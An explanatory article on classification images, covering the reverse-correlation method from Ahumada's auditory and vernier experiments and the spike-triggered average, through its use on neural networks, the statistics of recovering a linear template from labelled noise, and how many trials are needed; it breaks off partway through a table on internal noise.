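# Classification images: estimating a classifier's template from the noise it labels

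## What a classification image is and where the method came from

A classification image is a map of the weight that a person or a machine gives to each part of an image when choosing between labels. To make one, an experimenter presents many images containing random noise, records the label given to each, sorts the noise patterns by label, and subtracts the average of one group from the average of the other. Psychologists developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s to study hearing. Vision researchers began using it in the 1990s, and researchers now also apply it to neural networks.

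A classifier is any system, human or artificial, that gives each stimulus one of a fixed set of labels. In psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, such a system is called an observer.

### Ahumada's vernier experiment

Albert Ahumada, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, made his first classification images in vision in 1996. He wanted to know which features people use in a vernier task, which means judging whether two line segments line up, as when reading a caliper. He looks back on this work in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001).

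On each trial, the observer saw two lines side by side. The left line stayed at a fixed height, and the right line was either level with it or one pixel higher. A fresh random pattern, the noise field, lay over both. The observer answered "level" or "offset", and Ahumada recorded the lines, the noise field and the answer for every trial.

He then split the noise fields into four groups, one for each combination of stimulus and answer, and averaged each group pixel by pixel. Only the noise went into the averages, not the lines. Writing A(level, "offset") for the average noise on trials where the lines were level and the observer answered "offset", and so on for the rest, the combination was:

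classification image = [A(level, "offset") − A(level, "level")] + [A(offset, "offset") − A(offset, "level")]

Suppose a bright pixel at some point makes the observer more likely to answer "offset". The noise fields that preceded "offset" answers will then be slightly brighter at that point, on average, than those that preceded "level" answers, and subtracting one average from the other shows the difference. A pixel that doesn't influence the answer has the same average in both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of trials grows.

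Ahumada made two choices in this recipe that he regarded as arbitrary at the time. He subtracted averages rather than sums because the averages from error trials looked clearer than those from correct trials, and this gives each error more weight than each correct answer. He also gave the two kinds of stimulus equal weight. He later found that both choices were close to optimal when the two stimuli are equally common and the observer makes about as many errors on one as on the other.

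The image Ahumada published came from a single observer, whose initials matched Ahumada's, over 1,600 trials. An ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the stimulus, would put weight only on the right-hand side, because the left line never moves and so gives no information about the answer. This observer's image had weight on both sides, which means the observer was comparing the two lines. The pattern was also more blurred than the optics of the eye would predict. Ahumada tentatively attributed both results to uncertainty about position, since a person who does not know exactly where the lines are on the screen needs the left one as a reference.

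The image gave less decisive evidence about theories of vernier acuity. Some theories hold that the answer depends on a single filter shaped like a Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades out towards its edges. The image did not look like it came from one such filter, but Ahumada did not test this statistically. In a 1998 follow-up, Beard and Ahumada asked whether people judge the tilt of the pair as a whole or the local position of the lines, but their classification images fitted either account.

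A year later, in *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada reanalyzed the vernier data to test whether a weighted sum of pixels predicts the observers' answers well enough. They rejected that model, even with weights estimated separately for each observer. Agreement improved when they shrank the pattern of weights, applied it at many positions within a small window and kept the largest result. For two observers, agreement was best with a position uncertainty of about one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in either direction. The blur in an image like Ahumada's may therefore come partly from the observer applying a sharper pattern in slightly different places.

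### The model behind the method, on two pixels

The usual interpretation of a classification image assumes a simple model of how a classifier reaches its answer. A vernier task with only two pixels, one above the other, can show the model's parts. A level line lights the lower pixel (upper 0, lower 1), and an offset line lights the upper pixel (upper 1, lower 0).

The **template** is the set of weights by which the classifier multiplies the pixels, say +1 for the upper and −1 for the lower. The sum of the weighted pixels is the **decision variable**, which is −1 for a level line and +1 for an offset line. The classifier compares this sum with a fixed value, the **criterion**. If the criterion is 0, it answers "offset" whenever the decision variable is positive. A classifier is linear if its decision variable is a weighted sum of the pixels.

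If the line is level and the noise field raises the upper pixel by 0.9 and lowers the lower pixel by 0.4, the pixels become 0.9 and 0.6. The decision variable is then 0.3, and the classifier wrongly answers "offset". This noise field, which is bright above and dark below like the template, goes into the "offset" group.

People do not always give the same answer to the same image. In the model, this comes from **internal noise**, a random amount that the classifier itself adds to the decision variable. If that amount is −0.5 on a second showing of the same noisy image, the decision variable falls from 0.3 to −0.2 and the answer changes to "level". Ahumada reports results for an observer, CS, who looked for a faint Gabor patch over 5,900 trials in which every noisy image appeared twice. CS gave two different answers to 417 of the 1,477 pairs without the patch (28%) and to 24% of the pairs with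 it.

**d′** (d-prime) measures how well a classifier separates the two signals. It is the distance between the decision variable's means for the two signals, divided by its standard deviation. In the two-pixel task the means are −1 and +1, so the distance is 2. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere. If the noise is white with a standard deviation of 1 on each pixel, the decision variable has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so d′ is also about 1.41. With the criterion at 0, the classifier is right on 76% of trials. Internal noise as strong as the external noise would raise the standard deviation to 2, lowering d′ to 1 and accuracy to 69%. The observer CS reported the patch on 76% of the trials that contained it and 24% of those that did not, which gives a d′ of 1.40.

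**Response bias** is a tendency to give one label more often than the other, whatever the stimulus. In the model, it comes from the position of the criterion. In the two-pixel task without internal noise, moving the criterion from 0 to 0.5 reduces "offset" answers from 76% to 64% on offset trials and from 24% to 14% on level trials. The classifier still separates the two signals as well as before, so d′ stays at 1.41.

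An experimenter sees only the stimuli and the classifier's answers, and has to infer the template from them. If the classifier is linear and the noise is white and Gaussian, the classification image is proportional to the template, apart from sampling error, even if the classifier has internal noise and a response bias.

Task difficulty matters because errors are very informative. In 1998, Beard and Ahumada aimed for about 75% correct, to collect many errors while keeping the task easy enough for the observer to hold a stable template. They made the task harder by shortening the display and strengthening the noise. Ahumada later judged shortening the display a poor idea in theory, since it can lower performance only by worsening the template or adding internal noise. It did little damage, though, and it made the trials faster.

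A template can also reveal a strategy that the observer could not have described. In *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis*, published by the optics society SPIE, Craig Abbey, a vision researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives an example with ten pairs of noisy images. In each pair, the viewer has to pick the image with a faint blob at its centre. A model that chooses the image with the brighter centre gets six of the ten right, while most people get many or all of them. People probably compare the centre with its surroundings instead, which would give a template with positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them. Abbey also shows classification images from one observer in a related study. At 2.5% image contrast, the centre is narrower than at 25% and there is some evidence of negative weights beside it,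 which suggests this kind of strategy. The result at 25% suggests it less strongly. A template describes an observer doing a particular task under particular conditions, and it can change when the task or conditions change.

### From hearing to vision

In 1965 Ahumada was a graduate student looking for a thesis topic in the hearing laboratory of E. C. Carterette and M. P. Friedman. They suggested that he tape-record an ordinary detection experiment, in which listeners report on each trial whether they heard a tone in noise, and search the recordings for whatever had led to each answer. The first attempt failed because the tone, at levels where people could only just hear it, was so weak relative to the noise that he could not find it in the digitised recordings.

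Ahumada changed the experiment to make sure he would earn his degree. He narrowed the band of the noise and switched it on only for the short interval in which the tone might occur. He played the same tape to the listener repeatedly, so that averaging the ratings would reduce the effect of internal noise, and he reduced each sound to a single measurement, the energy passing through a filter tuned to the tone's frequency. *Detection of Tones Masked by Noise* (Ahumada, 1967) compared human listeners with energy detectors simulated on a digital computer. A very narrow filter's output best matched the listeners' ratings on trials with a tone, but a wider filter matched best on trials without one. A model with a single linear filter predicts the same width for both kinds of trial.

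Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds in 1971. They built each tone and noise from frequency components of known size, so they could regress the listeners' average ratings on the energy of each component and obtain one weight per frequency. These weights were in effect an auditory classification image for detecting a 500-hertz tone. They did not fit the linear model either. The weights on tone trials differed from those on noise-only trials, and many were negative, so more energy at those frequencies made a listener less likely to report the tone. Ahumada thought several linear channels, combined non-linearly, could explain this. A 1975 study by Ahumada, Marken and Sandusky divided the sounds by time as well as frequency and had similar results.

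The vernier experiments of 1996 and 1998 extended the technique to images, and most of the work since then has been on vision. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews fifteen years of this work, including findings on spatial vision, perceptual organisation and visual search. Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues used*, explain why research on hearing fell behind. An accurate image takes several thousand trials, and listening to very noisy sounds is tiring. The standard theory also assumes Gaussian noise, but the natural way to describe a speech sound is by its power at each time and frequency, which generally does not follow a Gaussian distribution.

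Varnet and colleagues overcame the second difficulty by using a different statistical model. They had three listeners each label 10,000 noisy recordings as "aba" or "ada". The classification images confirmed an idea from the 1950s that listeners tell the two apart mainly by a brief glide in the second formant (a resonance of the vocal tract) around the consonant.

### The spike-triggered average

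Physiologists arrived at a very similar procedure for single neurons. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace its introduction into neuroscience to de Boer and Kuyper's work on hearing in 1968, a year after Ahumada's thesis. In the visual version, the experimenter shows an animal a stream of frames of random noise and records when a neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. For each spike, the experimenter takes the frame that was on the screen a fixed time earlier, for example 50 milliseconds. The mean of these frames is the **spike-triggered average**. Averages taken at different delays show how the neuron's sensitivity to each part of the image changes over time. The method is also called reverse correlation because it works back from the response to the stimulus, and psychologists use the same term for classification images.

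Erich Sutter made one of the first such maps of a cell in a cat's visual cortex in 1975, with very little computing. He recorded the position of a moving dot on one analogue tape and the neuron's spikes on another, then played the tapes back a few milliseconds apart. Each spike triggered a camera pointed at the dot, and the exposures added up on the film. The developed picture showed the elongated light-preferring and dark-preferring zones that Hubel and Wiesel had described using other methods.

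Spikes and labels are both all-or-none, so neither is a linear function of the stimulus. For neurons, a theorem that Bussgang published in 1952 addresses this problem. If a cell filters white noise linearly and then fires at random at a rate that follows the filtered signal, the spike-triggered average is proportional to the filter. This result depends on how the spikes arise, and a cell that fired whenever the filtered signal crossed a threshold in either direction would give a different average.

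The two methods differ in how much of the system lies between stimulus and response. Ringach and Shapley restrict reverse correlation to neurons that sensory input drives directly, and exclude cells whose activity depends on memory, decisions or action. A classification image is computed from decisions, so its template reflects every stage from the eye to the choice of answer and does not show at which stage a given weight arose.

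### Machines as observers

The classifier can be a person or a machine. The experimenter needs the noise fields and the labels, but not the machine's internal weights or its gradients (the rates at which its outputs change with each pixel), so the method works even on a system that can only be queried. The experimenter can also compare a person and a machine directly by having both label the same noise and applying the same arithmetic to their answers.

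Unlike a person, a neural network with fixed weights also does not tire or learn between trials. It gives the same image the same label every time unless its builders have added randomness, so there is no internal noise to average away.

The larger gain is in the number of trials. Duwell and Greenberg (2026) write in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments Revealing Differences in Object Grouping* that experiments with people usually need 5,000 to 10,000 trials, and they name this inefficiency as the method's main limitation. Varnet and colleagues' listeners took about three hours to complete their 10,000 trials, in sessions spread over a week. A network that labels a thousand images a second would finish the same number in ten seconds and a million in about 17 minutes.

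Networks need the extra trials because their inputs are large. Varnet and colleagues point out that, in theory, the minimum number of trials equals the number of weights to estimate, and a clear image takes many more. Their analysis had 1,380 weights for the sound. A common input format for image classifiers, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, would need 150,528 weights. At those listeners' pace, a person would take about 45 hours to complete the minimum number of trials for that format, while the network would take two and a half minutes.

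## Why averaging labelled noise recovers the template

We can recover the template from labelled noise fields only if their averages have a known relation to the classifier's weights. For a linear classifier and white Gaussian noise, that relation is exact and can be proved in a few steps of algebra.

### The linear model in symbols

An image with d pixels is a list of d numbers. Let w be the template, g the signal (the level or offset lines in Ahumada's task) and n the noise field, each written as such a list. The expression w·n means "multiply each pixel of n by its weight and add up the products". The decision variable is then

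s = w·(g + n) + z

where z is the internal noise, a single random number. The classifier answers A if s is greater than the criterion c, and B otherwise. Each pixel of n is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². The internal noise has mean 0 and variance σ_z², and it does not depend on n.

The model comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions made under noise. In *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002) describe the decision variable as the cross-correlation of the stimulus with a template. Here, that cross-correlation is the weighted sum.

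The product w·g is constant for a given signal, so the rule "answer A if s > c" is equivalent to "answer A if w·n + z > c − w·g". Changing the signal therefore has the same effect as moving the criterion, and we can work out the result for one signal at a time.

### Splitting the noise into two parts

A two-pixel example has the template w = (0.8, 0.6), no signal, no internal noise, a criterion of 0 and noise of variance 1 on each pixel. If the noise field on one trial is (1.2, −0.5), the decision variable is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, which exceeds the criterion, so the classifier answers A.

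This noise field is the sum of a part along the template, 0.66 × (0.8, 0.6), and a part perpendicular to it, −1.12 × (−0.6, 0.8). The perpendicular part adds nothing to the decision variable, because 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The answer would still be A if that part were ten times larger or had the opposite sign.

If each noise field is a point on a graph with one axis per pixel, thousands of them form a round cloud centred on zero. A flat boundary through the centre, perpendicular to the template, separates the points the classifier labels A from those it labels B. Each A point has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the template's axis, which the classifier also labels A. Averaging the two cancels their components perpendicular to the axis, so the centre of the A half lies on the axis. The centre of the B half lies on the same axis in the opposite direction.

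The argument is the same for any number of pixels:

1. Write n as u·(w/|w|) + v, where |w| is the length of the template, u is the amount of noise along it and v is everything at right angles to it.
2. White Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so u and v are independent.
3. The answer depends on u and z only. The mean of v is therefore zero among the A trials and also among the B trials.
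4. The mean of n among the A trials is then the mean of u among those trials, multiplied by w/|w|. It points along w, because large values of u make answer A more likely.
5. Over all trials the mean of u is zero, so among the B trials it must be negative, and the mean of n points along −w.

The sizes follow from two facts about bell curves. Let D be the standard deviation of the decision variable, so that D² = σ²|w|² + σ_z². Let k = (c − w·g)/D, which is the distance from the mean decision variable to the criterion in standard deviations, and let P be the probability of answer A. When a standard bell-curve variable exceeds k, its mean is φ(k)/P, where φ(k) is the height of the curve at k. On A trials, the decision variable therefore lies D·φ(k)/P above its overall mean. On average, the external noise accounts for a fraction σ²|w|²/D² of that excess, and the internal noise accounts for the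 rest. This gives:

mean of n given A = (σ²/D) · [φ(k)/P] · w

mean of n given B = −(σ²/D) · [φ(k)/(1 − P)] · w

difference = (σ²/D) · [φ(k)/(P(1 − P))] · w

In the two-pixel example, D is 1, k is 0, P is one half and φ(0) is 0.399. The mean noise field is 0.798w = (0.638, 0.479) on A trials and has the opposite sign on B trials. Subtracting the B mean from the A mean gives 1.596w = (1.277, 0.957), whose two values are in the same 4 to 3 ratio as the weights.

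Either average alone would reveal the template, as the spike-triggered average does for a neuron. Subtracting one from the other uses all the trials and removes any constant offset in the noise, such as one caused by a display slightly too bright on one side.

The same effect can mislead structural biologists. In particle picking, software searches very noisy microscope images for patches that match a template of a molecule. *Structure from Noise* (2025) reports simulations on images containing only noise. The software assigned each selected sample to the template that correlated with it best, and when the noise was white, the average of each group closely matched the original template. A biologist could mistake that average for evidence of a real molecule. In a classification-image experiment, the experimenter wants to recover the template used to make the selection.

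### Why the noise should be Gaussian

Step 2 requires noise with the same distribution in every direction, a condition called spherical symmetry. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the same condition for the spike-triggered average, which can otherwise be a biased estimate of the neuron's receptive field. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere can still lack this symmetry.

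Suppose each of the two pixels is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6) answers A to (1, 1), where the weighted sum is 1.4, and to (1, −1), where it is 0.2. It answers B to the other two patterns. The mean noise is (1, 0) on A trials and (−1, 0) on B trials, so the classification image, which is the difference between them, is (2, 0). The second pixel's value in the image is zero, although its weight is three quarters of the first pixel's, because the sign of the weighted sum always matches the sign of the first pixel.

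The problem nearly disappears when hundreds of pixels have similar weight, because no single pixel determines the answer and the sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each one. Correlations between pixels, however, distort the average even when the noise is Gaussian.

### Internal noise and the lost scale

Adding internal noise of variance 1 to the two-pixel classifier reverses a quarter of the answers that the template alone would have produced, mostly for noise fields near the dividing line. The reversals depend on z, which is unrelated to the sideways part of the noise, so that part still averages to zero. The standard deviation D rises from 1 to 1.414, and the difference of means falls from 1.596w to 1.128w, or (0.903, 0.677). The classification image is 29% weaker but has the same shape, since the ratio of its two pixels is still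 4 to 3.

Internal noise can only reduce the image's amplitude. It increases D, and if the criterion is off centre, it also moves k closer to zero, which lowers the factor φ(k)/(P(1 − P)). The image would keep its shape even if the internal noise were not Gaussian, provided it was independent of the noise field.

Averaging doesn't recover the absolute size of the weights. A classifier with weights (8, 6), no internal noise and a criterion of 0 gives the same answers as the classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6), so both produce the image (1.277, 0.957). More generally, multiplying the template, the criterion and the internal noise by the same positive number doesn't change any answers, so no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish such classifiers. If one person's classification image is fainter than another's, the two people may therefore differ in internal noise rather than in how they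 weigh the pixels.

The length of the image gives some information about internal noise. If the classifier is linear and uses both answers equally often, the length is 1.596σ without internal noise and shorter with it. A length of 1.128σ would mean that internal noise contributes as much variance to the decision variable as the external noise does. But sampling error also makes the image longer, because chance differences add to every pixel, and nonlinearity makes it shorter. A neural network that always gives the same answer to the same input has no internal noise, so if it uses both answers equally often and its image is clearly shorter than 1.596σ, it is not linear.

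### The map as a correlation

The same map can be read as a measure of how strongly each pixel's noise varies with the answer. Code answer A as 1 and answer B as 0. For any pixel, the covariance between its noise and the answer is

P(1 − P) × (mean noise given A − mean noise given B)

This is an algebraic identity and holds for every classifier, linear or not. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

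correlation = (difference of means) × √(P(1 − P)) / (standard deviation of that pixel's noise)

If every pixel's noise has the same standard deviation, the correlation map and the difference of means have the same shape. In the two-pixel example, the correlations are 0.638 and 0.479 without internal noise, and 0.451 and 0.339 with it. A pixel with no weight would have a correlation of zero.

Borji and Lin write that the correlation reduces to the difference of means when the noise has zero mean and the observer is unbiased. (As printed, the numerator of their formula multiplies two expectations that are each zero; it should be the expectation of the product.) Zero-mean noise lets the experimenter skip subtracting the mean before multiplying the noise by the answers. An unbiased observer gives each answer equally often, which makes √(P(1 − P)) one half, so the correlation is the difference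 of means divided by 2σ. If the classifier answered A on 90% of trials, that factor would be 0.3 for every pixel, which would change the map's scale but not its shape.

Unequal noise across pixels changes the shape of the estimate. Suppose the second pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the first pixel's is still 1. Without internal noise, the difference of means becomes (0.885, 2.656) and the correlations become (0.443, 0.664). In both, the second pixel looks more important than the first, although its weight is smaller. The second pixel's noise does influence the answers more, because it varies more. Dividing each difference of means by its pixel's noise variance gives (0.885, 0.664), which restores the weights' ratio of 4 to 3.

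### Four averages when there are two signals

Most experiments with people include signals. Let N_SR be the mean noise field over trials with signal S and answer R. The formula that Ahumada used for the vernier task is then

C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_AB + N_BB)

The classification image can be regrouped as (N_AA − N_AB) + (N_BA − N_BB), where each difference compares the two answers for one signal. Both differences are proportional to the template w, so their sum is too.

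Suppose the classifier still has the template (0.8, 0.6) and no internal noise. Signal A is (0.5, 0.5) and signal B is (−0.5, −0.5), each shown on half the trials, and the criterion is 0. The mean decision variable is 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, so d′ is 1.4 and the classifier is right on 76% of trials.

| Signal | Answer | Trials per 1,000 | Mean noise field | As a multiple of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
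| A | A (correct) | 379 | (0.330, 0.247) | 0.412 |
| A | B (error) | 121 | (−1.032, −0.774) | −1.290 |
| B | A (error) | 121 | (1.032, 0.774) | 1.290 |
| B | B (correct) | 379 | (−0.330, −0.247) | −0.412 |

The formula gives C = 3.405w = (2.724, 2.043). The two signals differ by the same amount at both pixels, so an ideal observer would weight the pixels equally. The values in the classification image are instead in the ratio 4 to 3, the same as the weights in this classifier's template.

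For detection tasks, where the answers are "present" and "absent", *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* uses the same four averages, adding those for false positives and true positives and subtracting those for true negatives and false negatives. When the noise is correlated, the method first multiplies each noise field by the inverse of the noise covariance. The paper calls the linear template a strong assumption and warns that the more an observer departs from it, the more distorted the image may be.

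Averaging only the noise matters most when the experimenter ignores which signal was shown. If the classifier is usually right, the stimuli it labelled A mostly contain signal A, so the average of the full stimuli reflects the signal as well as the template. In the example, sorting the full stimuli by answer and subtracting the averages gives (1.515, 1.265), a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which lies between the template's ratio and the signals' ratio of 1 to 1. The easier the task, the more closely the result resembles the signals. Borji and Lin show both versions for a network that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and use the name "classification images" only for the version computed from noise alone. With the four-cell formula, the signals cancel even if the experimenter averages full stimuli, because each signal is added once and subtracted once.

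### Why errors tell more than correct answers

In the table, the mean noise on error trials is about three times as strong as on correct trials. When signal A is present, the decision variable starts at 0.7, and the classifier answers correctly unless the noise lowers it below zero. Almost any noise field leaves it above zero, including many that look nothing like the template. An error requires noise that lowers the decision variable by more than 0.7, and only noise fields that resemble the template with its sign reversed can do that.

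*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), a machine vision paper, describes the idea in terms of a decision function. With enough trials, an experimenter can find a function that separates A from B and makes the same mistakes as the observer. The mistakes distinguish the observer's template from the many others that would explain the correct answers about equally well, since any reasonable template gets the easy cases right.

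Error trials are rarer, however, so their average contains more chance variation. The best combination balances the two effects. Murray and colleagues derived the weighted sum of the four averages that gives the most accurate template, and for an unbiased observer it is the plain four-cell formula.

Each of the four averages can be treated as a separate measurement of the template. Its strength is the multiple of w in the table, and the variance of its sampling error is about σ² divided by its number of trials. This approximation is nearly exact when there are many pixels and each has only a small influence. The best way to combine such independent measurements is to weight each by its strength times its number of trials. This product is 1.290 × 121, or 156, for errors and 0.412 × 379, also 156, for correct answers. The two agree because an average's strength is inversely proportional to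 how often that answer occurs. All four averages should therefore get the same weight, with a plus for answer A and a minus for answer B.

Weighting the two averages equally gives each error trial about three times the weight of each correct trial, because the experimenter divides the sum for errors by 121 and the sum for correct trials by 379. Errors make up 24% of the trials but supply 76% of the information about the template, measured by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. This is why Ahumada got clearer results from subtracting averages than he would have from subtracting sums.

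Correlating the noise with the answers while ignoring the signals gives every trial the same weight. The result still has the right shape, but reaching the same precision takes about 36% more trials at 76% correct and 2.8 times as many at 90% correct. With no signal, the two methods are identical because answers can't be correct or incorrect.

Each trial gives less information when the task is easy, even with the best weights. For a linear classifier, 1,000 trials at 90% correct give about as much information as 540 trials of pure noise with both answers equally common. At 76% correct, they give as much as about 835 such trials, so the loss is small at the accuracy Beard and Ahumada aimed for.

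### How response bias changes the weights

A response bias leaves each of the four averages proportional to the template, so the plain formula still gives the right shape. But it is no longer the most efficient formula, because the classifier makes many more errors on one signal than on the other.

Suppose the criterion in the example moves from 0 to 0.5, so that the classifier answers A less often. It now answers A on 58% of the trials with signal A and on only 12% of those with signal B. The average N_BA is noisy because it comes from few trials, and N_BB is weak, at −0.219w, because it includes most of the signal-B trials. Together they provide less information about the template than the two averages for signal A, where the answers are more evenly split.

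The optimal formula gives each signal its own weight:

C = a·(N_AA − N_AB) + b·(N_BA − N_BB)

Here the weight a is the number of signal-A trials times φ(k_A), where k_A is the distance in standard deviations from the mean decision variable for signal A to the criterion. The weight b has the same form for signal B. With the criterion at 0.5, the distances are −0.2 for A and 1.2 for B, and the heights of the bell curve, φ, are 0.391 and 0.194. If both signals are equally common, the difference for signal A should count twice as much as the difference for signal B. If signal A appeared four times as often, it should count eight times as much.

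An experimenter can calculate these weights without knowing the template, because the answer rates determine the distances. A rate of 58% corresponds to −0.2 and a rate of 12% to 1.2. The two averages for the same signal always get equal and opposite weights, however strong the bias. This agrees with Ahumada, who recommends first subtracting one average image from the other for each stimulus, then derives weights for combining the results over stimuli and over observers.

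A moderate bias only slightly increases the number of trials needed. With the criterion at 0.5, the plain formula needs about 13% more trials than the optimal one for the same precision. With the criterion at 1.5, the classifier answers A on 21% of trials with signal A and 1.4% of those with signal B. The best weights are then in a ratio of about 8 to 1, and the plain formula needs two and a half times as many trials as the optimal one.

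### The connection with regression

Regression estimates how an outcome depends on several measurements at once. Here the outcome is the answer, coded 1 for A and 0 for B, and the measurements are the noise values of the pixels. Least-squares regression finds the weights b that best predict the answer from a weighted sum of these values. If X is a table with one row per trial and one column per pixel, and y is the list of answers, the solution for zero-mean noise is

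b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The product Xᵀy adds up the noise fields from the trials with answer A, which is the averaging step. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for differences in noise strength between pixels and for correlations among them. When the noise is white, XᵀX is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the correction only rescales the result. Similarly, Borji and Lin note that for neurons, a spike-triggered average corrected for the covariance of the stimulus is equivalent to least-squares regression.

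In the two-pixel example without internal noise, the regression weights are (0.319, 0.239), a quarter of the difference of means. If the noise on the first pixel rises by one unit, the predicted probability of answer A rises by 0.319. The linear regression can predict probabilities above 1 or below 0, but it still recovers the template's direction.

In an experiment with two signals, the regression also needs a term for which signal was present. Otherwise it amounts to correlating the noise with the answers and loses as much precision. If the observer is unbiased and the signals are equally common, the regression with this term reproduces the four-cell formula up to scale. For the observer whose criterion is 0.5, it weights the two signals 2.4 to 1, close to the optimal 2 to 1.

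A generalized linear model improves on this by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, so that the prediction is always a probability. If the internal noise is Gaussian, the linear classifier is already a model of this kind. Its probability of answering A to a given noisy image is

Φ((w·(g + n) − c)/σ_z)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Statisticians call a model with this curve a probit regression. Its weights estimate w/σ_z, the template measured in units of internal noise. For the two-pixel classifier with internal noise of variance 1, they would be (0.8, 0.6).

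Averaging is in effect the first step of the probit regression. If a fitting program starts with every pixel weight at zero and matches the predicted answer rate for each signal to the observed rate, the fit improves fastest in the direction of the optimal weighted sum for a biased observer. With white Gaussian noise, this first step already points towards the template. Murray counts both the optimal weighted sum and the generalized linear model among the key developments in the method.

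Varnet and colleagues used a generalized linear model for their speech sounds and credit Knoblauch and Maloney with introducing the approach. Unlike averaging, it does not require Gaussian noise, because the model predicts each answer from the noise actually presented and does not rely on the sideways parts cancelling. In the example with pixels of +1 and −1, a probit regression would recover the second pixel's weight if the classifier had some internal noise. The model also lets the experimenter assume that neighbouring weights are similar, which reduces the number of trials needed but would make the estimate of a sharp-edged template too smooth.

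Macke and Wichmann (2010), in *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data*, applied logistic regression, which uses a slightly different S-shaped curve, to people's judgements of faces. They call the resulting template a decision image and stress that it can predict how a person will respond to a new stimulus, as well as mark the important regions, because it defines a direction in the space of all stimuli.

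Both kinds of S-shaped regression give no finite best estimate when the classifier is linear and has no internal noise. The classifier's answers then follow the template perfectly, so making the fitted weights larger always improves the fit. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. Averaging and least squares give finite results without a penalty, which is convenient for neural networks, since they usually have no internal noise.

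## How many trials are needed and how chance patterns are ruled out

Because the number of trials is finite, each pixel of a classification image contains some leftover noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives each label on half of n trials, the difference between the average noise for the two labels has a standard error of 2σ/√n at every pixel, including pixels that the classifier ignores. With σ = 1 and 1,000 trials, the standard error is 0.063, and halving it takes four times as many trials.

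Even random answers produce a classification image, and it may contain blobs and streaks that look like features. Experimenters therefore have to estimate beforehand how many trials they need for the template to stand out, and test afterwards whether chance could have produced the pattern.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, who derived the optimal weights for the four averages, also derived a formula for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the result. Here the signal is the part of the image that comes from the template, and the noise is the leftover part. If the classifier is linear and has no response bias, and SNR means the ratio of the squared lengths of the two parts, then

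SNR = (n/d) × 1/(1 + r²) × φ(d′/2)²/(P(1 − P))

where n is the number of trials, d is the number of pixels and P is the proportion of correct answers. The ratio r compares the internal noise in the decision variable with the external noise, both as standard deviations. As before, φ is the height of the bell curve.

Because of the first factor, doubling the trials doubles the ratio, and an image with twice as many pixels needs twice as many trials to reach the same ratio. The second factor is 1 for a classifier without internal noise and one half for a classifier whose internal noise is as strong as the external noise, so the classifier with internal noise needs twice as many trials as the one without.

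The third factor falls as d′ rises, from 0.637 when the classifier is at chance to 0.622 at 60% correct, 0.539 at 75% and 0.342 at 90%. The SNR at 60% correct is only 15% higher than at 75%, so making the task harder to lower accuracy below 75% saves few trials.

### Trials per pixel

The cosine between two images measures how similar their patterns are, regardless of contrast. It is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The expected cosine between a classification image and the template has a simple form if the classifier is linear, has no internal noise, labels pure noise (so d′ is 0), and uses both labels equally often.

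The template part of the image has a length of 1.596σ, as the previous section found. The leftover noise has a standard error of 2σ/√n at each of d pixels, which gives it a length of about 2σ√(d/n). With many pixels, it lies almost at right angles to the template. By Pythagoras' theorem,

expected cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2n))

The table applies this to a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and to the common network input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours.

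| Trials | 784 pixels | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 6.7 trials per pixel, or about 5,300 for the small image and a million for the large one. People need more trials; someone whose internal noise is as strong as the external noise, and who is right 75% of the time, needs about 16 per pixel, or 12,400 for the small image.

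In this formula, d is the number of weights that the experimenter estimates separately. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces d. Dividing the large image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels leaves 2,352 weights, which raises the expected cosine after 10,000 trials from 0.20 to 0.85 if the template is nearly constant within each block. Noise built from fewer components can have a similar effect.

Early research on hearing used very coarse maps. Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025), in *FastACI*, repeated the 1975 tone-detection experiment of Ahumada, Marken and Sandusky to demonstrate fastACI, their free toolbox for running and analysing such auditory experiments. Each of four listeners heard 3,200 bursts of noise, half of them containing a brief tone. The analysis divided each sound into five time segments and five frequency bands, giving 25 weights to estimate, with 128 trials per weight. As in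 1975, energy at the tone's frequency during and after the tone made listeners more likely to report it, and energy in the surrounding bands made them less likely. Energy just before the tone also made them more likely to report it, which the original study had not found.

### Measuring internal noise with repeated stimuli

The SNR formula includes the ratio of internal to external noise. An experimenter can estimate this ratio by showing each stimulus twice with the same noise field and counting how often the two answers differ.

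In the linear model, the decision variables on the two showings have a correlation of ρ = 1/(1 + r²), which is the share of their variance that comes from external noise. If the stimuli are pure noise and the classifier uses both answers equally often, its two answers differ on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the pairs, with the angle in radians.

| Internal noise ÷ external noise | Pairs with different answers | Trials needed, relative to no internal noise |
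|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
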